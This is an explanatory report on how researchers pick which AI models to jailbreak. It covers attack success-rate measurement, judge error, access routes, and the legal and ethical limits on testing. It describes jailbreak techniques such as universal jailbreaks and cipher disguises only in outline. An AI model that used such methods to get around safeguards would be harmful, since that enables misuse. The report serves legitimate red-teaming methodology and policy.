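# Choosing Which AI Models to Attack in Red-Teaming Research: Scope, Evidence and Ethics

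## What does it mean to choose a target for AI red-teaming?

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and computer security borrowed it before AI researchers did. The official US definition, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, is a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the entry, testers often work under controlled conditions and with the developer's help, but much of the research on language models has neither feature. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for testing by outsiders of systems already on the market, sometimes without the company's explicit consent. People also use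 the word for AI testing of every kind. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, criticises this because red-teaming is only one phase of a proper search for weaknesses.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that answers questions about its novels but must never give away an ending. An employee who tries to coax endings out of it is red-teaming it. If she gets one by asking the chatbot to correct a made-up book report, she has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. If the same wording, with only the title changed, works for nearly every novel in the catalogue, she has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a class of forbidden requests.

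The share of the class that a jailbreak must open to count as universal is a matter of convention. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the safety organisation FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five areas of misuse, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays outsiders up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It sets a list of harmful biology questions and grades the answers for detail and accuracy. It does not pay for narrow jailbreaks, which depend on the specifics of one request.

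### A target is more than a model's name

The target of a study is the specific model version or product that the researchers attack, together with its safeguards and the way they access it. The core of the target is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which also encode any refusal behavior the developer has trained. Many developers also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies and block suspicious ones. Other safeguards include hidden instructions, account rules and monitoring.

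Classifiers alone can turn one model into two very different targets. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first set cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public with heavy safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for a few approved partners with fewer. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 was public for only a few days from 9 June before a US government order led Anthropic to suspend it, and it returned on 1 July with the new classifier. Testers who attacked Fable 5 in June and in July therefore faced different targets under the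 same name. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who does not record those notices may attribute Opus 4.8's replies to Fable 5.

A model's behaviour also depends on how its weights are stored and run. Operators often compress a model, storing each number less precisely to save memory, and *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that a heavily compressed copy complied with more unsafe requests than the original. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the software used to run the model and saw one small open model's vulnerability to jailbreaks change by 8.9 percentage points. They also analysed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely report which software they used. Outsiders testing a hosted model may have no way to know what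 they are testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists, among the obstacles to evaluation, providers that switch to compressed or weaker models at busy times without telling anyone.

Test results can also depend on how researchers reach the model. Most use an API (application programming interface), the paid channel that lets one program query another, while most members of the public use a chat app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes and found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The gap was much wider in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT with simulated users who voiced delusions or conspiracy theories. ChatGPT-4o pointed them towards outside help 40 times as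 often in the chat app as through the API. The study also compared its October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's API with another project's August run of the same opening prompts. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, and the ratio had roughly reversed by October. Neither study attacked safeguards, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to jailbreaks, but the findings are good reason to record the access route and the date.

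Timm and colleagues give a usable description of their targets. They name each model version and the week they tested it (29 June or 13 July 2026), state that they sent every request through the developer's own API with no agent tools attached, and list how much reasoning each model did before answering. The reasoning setting belongs in the description because longer reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

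### Kinds of target, from most access to least

Researchers classify a tester's access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and sees only outputs. With white-box access, the tester also sees the weights and the model's internal activity, and can retrain it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define grey-box access as falling between the two. Testers with this access can see part of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word, or can retrain the model on their own data. The meaning of grey-box varies across fields. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for a business that deploys another company's model and so has the logs, the hidden instructions and the record of an agent's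 actions, but no access to the internals.

| Kind of target | What an outside tester can see | What an outside tester can change |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Weights, internal activity, all outputs; often not the training data | Anything in the tester's own copy, including its refusal training |
| Closed model behind a paid interface | Outputs, sometimes word probabilities or a view of the reasoning | Prompts, standing instructions, settings such as reasoning level |
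| Consumer product | What an ordinary user sees | The conversation and a few account settings |
| Agent connected to other people's systems | Its replies and some of its actions | Its instructions and some of the material it reads; through its actions, systems the tester does not own |
| Restricted release | Much the same as a paid interface, after approval | Much the same as a paid interface, within the terms of approval |
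| Model used only inside the developer | Nothing, unless the developer invites the tester in | Nothing, unless the developer invites the tester in |

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, suits careful experiments because the tester's copy never changes. It also runs without the classifiers a company might put around a hosted version, unless the tester adds some. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or another host. Longpre and colleagues observe that when such a service refuses a request, an outsider can hardly tell whether a filter blocked it, the model declined, or the interface cut the answer off.

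Researchers can see even less of how consumer products work. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the behaviour of chat apps through the API, using a range of settings and hidden instructions that had leaked or circulated publicly, but could not do so reliably. A researcher who wants to know what the public gets therefore has to test the app itself. This is slow because providers limit usage, and the team kept to 150 queries every three hours to stay within those limits.

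An agent is a model that can act, for instance by reading email, running code or placing orders. Testing one means testing the model together with its tools and permissions, and a successful attack can have effects outside the conversation. The business that deploys the agent can see far more of what the agent does than an outsider can, because it holds the logs.

A tester's options with restricted releases and internal models depend on the access the developer grants. Invited evaluators sometimes receive versions that nobody else can use: an early snapshot from training, a "helpful-only" version without refusal training, or the finished model with its classifiers switched off. Charnock and colleagues class all of these as black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only outputs. The term therefore describes how much of a model's internals a tester can see, not how well guarded the model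 was, so two "black-box" studies of the same model can differ enormously in difficulty.

### How researchers calculate attack success rate

Most studies summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts judged successful. The rate means little unless readers also know which requests were used, how many tries were made, and who or what judged success.

The same jailbreak can have different success rates on the same chatbot, depending on how many times the tester tries it and how successes are counted. In the publisher's chatbot example, suppose a tester uses one jailbreak to ask for the endings of ten novels, five times each, and a careful human reads all 50 replies. Two endings come out every time, four come out once in five tries, and four never come out. That makes 14 successes in 50 attempts, or 28%. Counted by novel, six of the ten endings leaked at least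 once, which is 60%. If the tester had stopped after one round, and one of the four occasional leaks had occurred in that round, the result would have been three in ten, or 30%.

If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which rises quickly with more tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses per request, while its rival scored 31% using a single response. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 0.98, so the comparison could not show which method was better. The same team put forbidden requests, with no jailbreak, to an older open-weight model 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of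 the requests succeeded at least once.

Best-of-many scoring may be the right measure of the threat from a patient attacker, who gets many tries. But it is a mistake to compare a best-of-many score with a one-try score.

Then there is the judge, the person or (usually) program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. For single tries, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as:

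measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses. It missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. A judge with those error rates would report a rate of about 23% for the novels, where the true rate per attempt was 28%. That undercount does little harm to a ranking if it is the same for every model, but judges can err differently on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rate is 60% for the system where the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms, and 46% for the one where they are mostly misses.

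*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit in which leading automated judges did no better than chance, on average, on the outputs of attacked models. FAR.AI's judge agreed with its human labellers 89% of the time, perhaps because it combined three scores and used a marking guide written for each request. A judge's accuracy in one study is probably a poor guide to its accuracy in another, so each team has to check its own judge.

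The requests need the same scrutiny. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activities. They found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such a list may mean that the model is answering reasonable questions.

### Who does the testing

Academic researchers mostly want general knowledge about which attacks work, which defences hold, and how models compare. Many prefer to study widely used products because flaws in them pose immediate risks to millions of people. Developers want to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and they hire others to help. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, found that staff at outsourcing firms described their work as simulating an attacker to detect technical risks, while technology companies'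 own employees gave more weight to interpreting the system's responses and to human factors.

Government institutes want to know whether safeguards will withstand misuse that threatens national security. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June change.

Paid crowds supply numbers and variety. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes gig workers who do red-teaming by the task, often with little expertise at first, and unpaid volunteers such as those at a 2023 public challenge at the DEF CON security conference. Hobbyists have also taken part from the start. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 early practitioners in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, including professors, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis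 farm. Curiosity and fun motivated most of them, along with some concern about harm.

Anyone choosing a target faces three separate questions. The first is whether the test is permitted, which depends on the law, the company's terms of service and any safe harbor (a promise not to punish good-faith research). The second is whether the test is informative, including whether an attack that works on this target would also work on others. The third is whether the test is right, given who might be harmed. A test can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another. For example, attacking a downloaded model on a private computer may be lawful and harmless but reveal little about a heavily guarded commercial product. A developer may give full permission for an attack on a live email agent, and the test may reveal a great deal, but it may also expose the messages of people who never agreed to take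 part.

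## Why do most studies attack models that anyone can use?

Most published attacks target models that anyone can use, either open-weight models or closed ones sold to the public. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of work since 2022, classifies 116 distinct jailbreak attacks. Six papers from 2026 illustrate which models researchers choose and why, but they are too few to show how common each choice is.

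Two of the papers are mainly about how jailbreaks work. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) uses a model from physics to explain how success rises as an attacker makes more attempts. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary instructions, such as a request to act as a tutor, change how often an attack succeeds. Three papers propose stronger automated attacks: *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) and *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tests known attacks on three recent Claude models.

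| Paper | Models attacked | Age of models at publication | Reason given or evident | What it says on ethics or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biroli, September | Five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2) | About two years | Frontier models would take too much computing, and their terms of service forbid it | Studies an established attack, for the benefit of defenders |
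| Park and colleagues, August | Seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Vicuna) | About two to three years | To cover the models that recent jailbreak papers use | Uses existing attacks only and releases nothing that would help misuse |
| Hu and colleagues, *Red-TTT*, October | Llama 3 8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A few months to two and a half years | None in the main text | For authorised testing, not for targeting deployed systems |
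| Hu and colleagues, *Jailbreak-Zero*, January | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and others | Roughly one and a half to two and a half years | A small open model stands in for large or closed ones because of limited resources and rate limits | Red-teaming supports safe and responsible use |
| Burzyński and colleagues, October | gemma-4-31b-it, gpt-oss-120b (both open-weight) | About 14 months for gpt-oss-120b; Gemma 4 is newer | The method needs altered copies of the target | Helps developers find flaws before deployment |
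| Franco, June, later revised | Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 (all closed) | Recent; Fable 5 came out in the month of the first version | To measure how robust current frontier models are | Defensive research; cuts harmful replies short; Anthropic did not authorise it |

Five of the six papers rely wholly or partly on open-weight models, most of which were more than a year old. The ethics statements mainly justify publishing an attack and say little about the choice of target. *Red-TTT* comes closest to addressing that choice, since its statement rules out use against deployed systems, but one of its four targets, GPT-4.1 mini, is a commercial model.

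### Access, cost and the need for weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model without permission, and any paying customer can use most closed ones. Franco reached all three Claude models through a hosted gateway, and the paper ends with a notice that Anthropic neither authorised nor endorsed the work. This independence is valuable because testers who need a company's invitation also need to stay on good terms with it. A customer's contract may still forbid the test. Easy access explains why researchers pick public models over restricted ones, but not why so many of them prefer a small open-weight model to a current commercial product.

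The number of replies that some studies need is another reason for that preference. For each of two Qwen models, Biroli took 400 harmful requests, made 100 variants of each, and sampled 300 replies to every variant, for a total of 12 million replies per model. A further run used 10,000 variants of each request. *Jailbreak-Zero* generates between 1,000 and 10,000 candidate prompts at a time and checks five replies to each. The paper found this impractical on large or closed models, so it screened the prompts on Llama 3 8B first.

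A large project on a commercial model can run out of credit. Franco's study did so during one attack campaign against Fable 5.1 and abandoned the campaign. As a result, Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, faced only two of the four families of attack.

But not every study needs so many queries. Franco still made about 67,000 attempts on Opus 4.8. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four attacking models hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets about 70 harmful requests, or roughly 2,500 conversations. A team can afford to test whether a commercial model can be broken, but measuring how the success rate changes over thousands of tries per request costs much more.

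Some methods also need the model's weights. Burzyński and colleagues train their attacker against altered copies of the target, which no customer of a closed service can make. Park and colleagues read the model's internal state just before it replies. *Red-TTT* and *Jailbreak-Zero* need only the target's replies, yet both use Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024. The reason for using it must instead be cost or comparison with earlier work.

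### Repeating a study, and comparing it with earlier ones

With an open-weight model, another team can download the same file years later and rerun the experiment, if it also matches the software and settings. Researchers can't count on this with closed models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers update many influential models without announcing it and may patch them as new attacks appear. If a later team cannot reproduce a jailbreak, it may not be able to tell whether the first team made a mistake or the developer fixed the flaw.

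A closed model can also become unavailable partway through a study. A team that began testing Fable 5 just before its suspension in June 2026 could not have finished the work against the same safeguards.

Even when the models stay available, the rest of the experiment may change. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, using the same requests and panel of judges but a newer attacking model. On the attacks that all three models faced, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Franco accepts that a stronger attacker may account for part of the increase, and that rerunning the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would show whether it does. Anyone could do that rerun at any time with a downloaded model, but with Fable 5 it depends on Anthropic continuing to offer the same version with the same safeguards.

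Researchers also choose models that anyone can use, especially old ones, so that they can compare their attacks with those in earlier papers. They have to show that a new attack beats existing ones, and the easiest way is to test it on the models that earlier papers attacked. Park and colleagues chose their seven models for "comprehensive coverage of models benchmarked in recent jailbreak literature". *Red-TTT* has four targets, but its broadest comparison with earlier attacks uses only Llama 3 8B.

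Standard benchmarks reinforce the habit. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, from 2024, gave researchers shared sets of harmful requests and ways of judging replies. An author who adopts one can compare new results with published ones, but only for models that earlier authors also tested. Each new paper adds results for the same models, which gives the next author more reason to use them.

The requests and judging tools have lasted better than the original targets. In October 2026, *Red-TTT* still used HarmBench's requests and automated judge, but applied them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026. Biroli used the same judge to check another, and Park and colleagues reported additional results on JailbreakBench. Some older models are still used, though, and Llama 2, from 2023, appears in both Park's study and *Jailbreak-Zero*.

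Studies that share a target and a benchmark do not always produce comparable results. *Jailbreak-Zero* and *Red-TTT* both report how well two existing attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR, work on Llama 3 8B with HarmBench requests. *Jailbreak-Zero* gives a success rate of 62% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 66% for PAIR, while *Red-TTT* gives 27% for AutoDAN-Turbo and between 11% and 15% for PAIR. The two papers may have differed in the number of tries, the attacking model or the definition of success, and any of these could produce such a gap.

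The choice of judge matters just as much. On one set of replies, Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and HarmBench's judge flagged 0.3%. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, checked whether replies that earlier work had counted as successful jailbreaks gave correct and usable instructions. On three of four public benchmarks, they reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes as invalid. Their standard is deliberately strict, and a model that gives wrong instructions has still failed to refuse. Hagendorff and colleagues declined to compare their success rate with those of other studies because methods of deciding what counts as a jailbreak vary. Comparison is therefore a good reason to include an old model only if the researchers rerun the earlier attacks themselves under the same conditions.

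### Relevance to users, and flaws already within reach

Researchers also commonly argue that flaws in a popular product matter because people are using it now. Hagendorff and colleagues picked a mix of the most widely used models and the frontier models of mid-2025. GPT-4o, which they call arguably the most widely adopted, gave a reply with the maximum harm score to 61% of the requests, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V3 and 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

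Their headline success rate of 97% is the share of requests for which at least one attacker got the worst score from at least one of the nine targets. It therefore reflects the weakest models in the set, and readers interested in one product need its separate figures. Relevance to users is also a poor reason to attack a small model from 2023, unless the study shows that people still rely on it. Some may, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

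The main ethical argument is that attackers already have the same access to a public model as the researcher, so testing it gives them no new access. Publishing the result also warns users and developers about a flaw that others could find. This argument is most convincing for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can train the refusals away and would gain little from a jailbreak. Burzyński and colleagues removed refusals this way to prepare for their experiment.

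The argument is weaker for closed models. An attacker who can query a model does not necessarily know how to break it, and a published method saves the work of finding a way. Developing an attack on a low-risk model also doesn't guarantee that the attack is low-risk. *Jailbreak-Zero* screened its prompts on Llama 3 8B, then reported success rates of 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5. Anyone who defends a study because its target was a small open model should also consider which other models the attack might work on.

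### Are attacks on older models worth publishing?

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (April 2025), the security researcher Javier Rando argues that many of these papers should not exist. Rando compares jailbreak research to the competition for small accuracy gains on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. The typical paper, in Rando's account, takes models already known to be vulnerable to one method and shows that a variant scores 5% higher. Rando notes that researchers still evaluate defences with GCG, one of the original automated attacks, rather than its marginally better successors. Rando considers a paper worthwhile if it breaks a model or defence that its makers claim is robust, or explores a new kind of threat, such as attacks on agents.

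Some results in the sample support the criticism. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, an older attack had already reached 100% on Llama 3 8B, so the new method could at best tie with it. Park and colleagues found that one existing attack succeeded on 88% to 98% of requests against five of their seven models under default conditions. Researchers cannot tell which of two strong attacks is better by testing them on targets this weak. *Jailbreak-Zero*'s test on a hardened version of Llama 3 8B is more useful, and closer to what Rando asks for. On that version, the best earlier method in the comparison succeeded 44% of the time and the new one 83%.

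However, older models are not always easier to attack. The attack that succeeded on 88% of requests against Llama 3 8B in Park's study succeeded on only 2% against Llama 2 7B, an older model from the same developer. In *Jailbreak-Zero*'s comparison, earlier attacks succeeded against Llama 2 7B between 32% and 60% of the time, but every one of them did better against Llama 3 8B.

In a position paper, Rando and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, see two good reasons for attack research: to expose real security flaws where the potential harm is clear, and to advance scientific understanding, preferably through narrow, well-defined problems. They want each paper to state its reason so that readers can judge it accordingly. A small open model may be a good target for a scientific study but a poor one for a study of present-day risk. Problems arise when a paper experiments on a small open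 model and then draws conclusions about present-day risk.

The main argument for attacking small open models is that researchers can see how they work. Biroli, for example, compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A typical variant of a harmful request succeeded about half the time on the raw model. The training raised the estimated baseline resistance nearly fourfold, which suggests that the resistance comes from training rather than the model's design. Biroli also found that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 resist attacks in different ways, Gemma through high baseline resistance and Llama through lower sensitivity to disturbances in the input. Customers of a closed service can rarely obtain the raw model, which the first comparison requires.

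Park and colleagues used old models and existing attacks to find something new. They kept each attack fixed and changed only the model's standing instructions, giving it a personality unrelated to safety. In the most extreme case, the success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. They then trained a simple classifier on the internal state of Llama 2 13B just before it replied. The classifier separated successful from failed attacks with a score of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They chose this model because the attack succeeded on 14% of requests by default, which left room for the rate to rise or fall. The internal analysis covers only one model and one attack, and they do not claim that the pattern they found causes the failures.

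Rando also reports colleagues' reply that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would rather see newcomers work on more promising problems. Studying mechanisms seems a sound reason to attack an old model when a study actually uses the model's weights. When a study needs only the model's replies, the reason has to be cost, repeatability or comparison.

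### What the habit leaves untested

Tests on downloaded models usually leave out the safeguards around commercial products, and buying access to a closed model only partly solves this problem. Franco did not model the output filters, monitoring and other safeguards that a finished product might add, and expects they would lower the attacks' success rates.

Attacks taken from the literature may also differ from those that skilled people devise against a live system, so the failure of well-known templates is weak evidence about what an expert could build. Franco tried a set of fixed disguises, including standard encodings and ciphers, in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. They succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who were attacking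 deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 involve ciphers. Some combine several techniques.

Agents have received less attention than chat models, and *SoK* describes attacks on agents as an emerging area. Languages other than English are another gap. Biroli tested only in English and warns that models may be easier to jailbreak in some other languages.

Researchers who test only what the public can use cannot examine restricted or internal models. For example, an outsider who attacks Fable 5 is testing defences, some of which its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, lacks. The outsider also learns nothing directly about the approval process that is supposed to keep Mythos 5 from people who would misuse it.

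## Are researchers allowed to attack the model they choose?

Researchers may attack most open-weight models on their own computers without asking anyone. For closed models they usually need the developer's permission, because the terms of service forbid jailbreaking. Researchers who test without permission face three risks that people often confuse. They may breach a contract, which gives the company grounds to sue. The company may close their account, which it can do without going to court. They may also break the law, and whether they have done so depends on statutes and judges, not just on the company's terms.

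Account closure seems the most likely of these. Longpre and colleagues, who proposed a safe harbor for AI testing in 2024, knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Their examples of lawsuits and legal threats against researchers come from computer security and social media. Fear of a lawsuit can still deter researchers, and a suspension disrupts any other work that depends on the account.

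### What developers and hosts forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but permit research, evaluation and benchmarking within their limits. A researcher may therefore test a model's mathematical ability, but needs an invitation to test its safeguards. OpenAI can cut off users who break the rules, and those users can appeal. It also grants exceptions case by case, each for one partner and one approved use. The only example it gives is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

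The contract also depends on how the researcher reaches the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual users of ChatGPT, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which have their own version. Business terms cover the API. Individual users may not bypass safety measures or extract outputs automatically. The ban on automatic extraction is a problem for researchers who want to test the chat app with thousands of scripted questions, even harmless ones. Most disputes go to arbitration, but OpenAI can ask a court to order someone to stop abusing the service.

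Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking and prompt injection (slipping an AI system instructions that override its own) "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Penalties range from a warning or slower service to termination, and a banned user may not return through another account. The policy also applies to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, so researchers who use a gateway, as Franco did, still need Anthropic's permission.

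Anthropic's policy makes an exception for using Claude to look for security flaws in other computer systems if the user owns the system, its owner has agreed, or the work is part of an authorised bug bounty. This exception doesn't cover jailbreaking Claude itself, which comes under a separate rule with no general exception for researchers.

Hosts add their own rules. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one API, requires prior approval for any jailbreaking or prompt injection under its *Red Teaming* policy. Applicants must describe the research, the models, the types of attack and the timetable. Approval usually takes five business days, and OpenRouter may refuse. OpenRouter explains that most developers' terms do not support red-teaming, and that approval lets it coordinate with developers before they flag the account. Testers who skip approval risk a ban by one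 developer or by OpenRouter itself. The social network X, which carries the chatbot Grok, added jailbreaking and prompt injection to its list of forbidden conduct in terms that took effect on 15 January 2026.

Licences for open-weight models are usually looser. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that Burzyński and colleagues attacked, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use and modify the model for any purpose. But some licences contain restrictions. Google's use policy for its earlier Gemma models forbids attempts to get around safety filters, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 ends if someone uses the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. A researcher who attacks a downloaded model can therefore still breach a contract, but the developer can't see what happens on a private computer and has no account to suspend.

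### The law in the United States

The main US anti-hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and it allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. A customer who sends a jailbreak to a paid model has permission to use the service, but not in that way. Longpre and colleagues warn that a developer could sue on this basis, but say the legal analysis is complicated.

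The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* makes such a case harder to win. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. Although his purpose broke the rules, the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who breaks a usage policy is probably not hacking. A test that reached other customers' data would be much riskier.

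In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The policy guides federal prosecutors and does not stop a company from suing.

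It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers. A researcher who gets a chatbot to produce hate speech has found a flaw that may not count as a security flaw. Ilona Cohen is chief legal and policy officer at HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, she said that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had already pressed the department for guidance on this.

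A different statute, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that a model's safeguards are such locks. Security researchers had already won an exemption, and petitioners later sought another for research on bias and similar problems in generative AI. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected the petition on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Office reasoned that an exemption would not help because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201. That reasoning does not settle whether jailbreaking can violate the section. The Office considers new exemptions every three years, so the next opportunity is in 2027.

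Some content is illegal to produce for any reason. Longpre and colleagues point out that in some jurisdictions a person who knowingly prompts a model for such content commits a crime, even during red-teaming, and that the problem is greatest with image and video generators. Companies cannot waive the law, which also applies to models on a researcher's own computer. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors.

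Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills on frontier AI from seven states. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) counts four that had become law by August, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to do things such as publish a safety framework and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or gives a safe harbor to those who use a frontier model for authorised security work.

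The review is about people who use a model to test other systems, so it bears only indirectly on attacks against the model itself. Disclose.io worries that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers one more reason to refuse any request that resembles hacking. It calls this an inference and concedes that developers refused such requests before the bills existed. Most of the bills are also aimed at disasters that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Connecticut's law helps a little by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation. An authorised test therefore falls outside the risk that developers must plan for, although a developer may still treat it as misuse.

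### The law in the European Union

EU countries must make it a crime to enter a computer system "without right" by breaking a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. As in the United States, much depends on whether the owner authorised the access.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than US law towards protecting outside testers. Developers who sign the safety chapter of this voluntary code agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models once these are on the market. They also agree not to take legal or technical action against those evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. This comes close to a safe harbor, but the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so the code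 does not protect everyone who has an account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined.

### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbor

Before writing their proposal, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found evidence of an appeals process for enforcement decisions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. Several companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

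As far as the group knew, the image-generator company Midjourney suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its system reproduced copyrighted images. The company gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, Longpre and seven co-authors announced an open letter supporting the proposal. The post mentions two partial exceptions among the seven companies. Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API if testers disclosed flaws properly, though it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

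The proposal asks companies for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The company would treat their work as authorised under the anti-hacking statute, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive the terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith.

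The second commitment is a technical safe harbor, which protects the researcher's account. It is needed because a company can keep a legal promise not to sue and still close the account. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also run an access program with independent review of proposals, and could not limit research because it conflicted with the company's interests.

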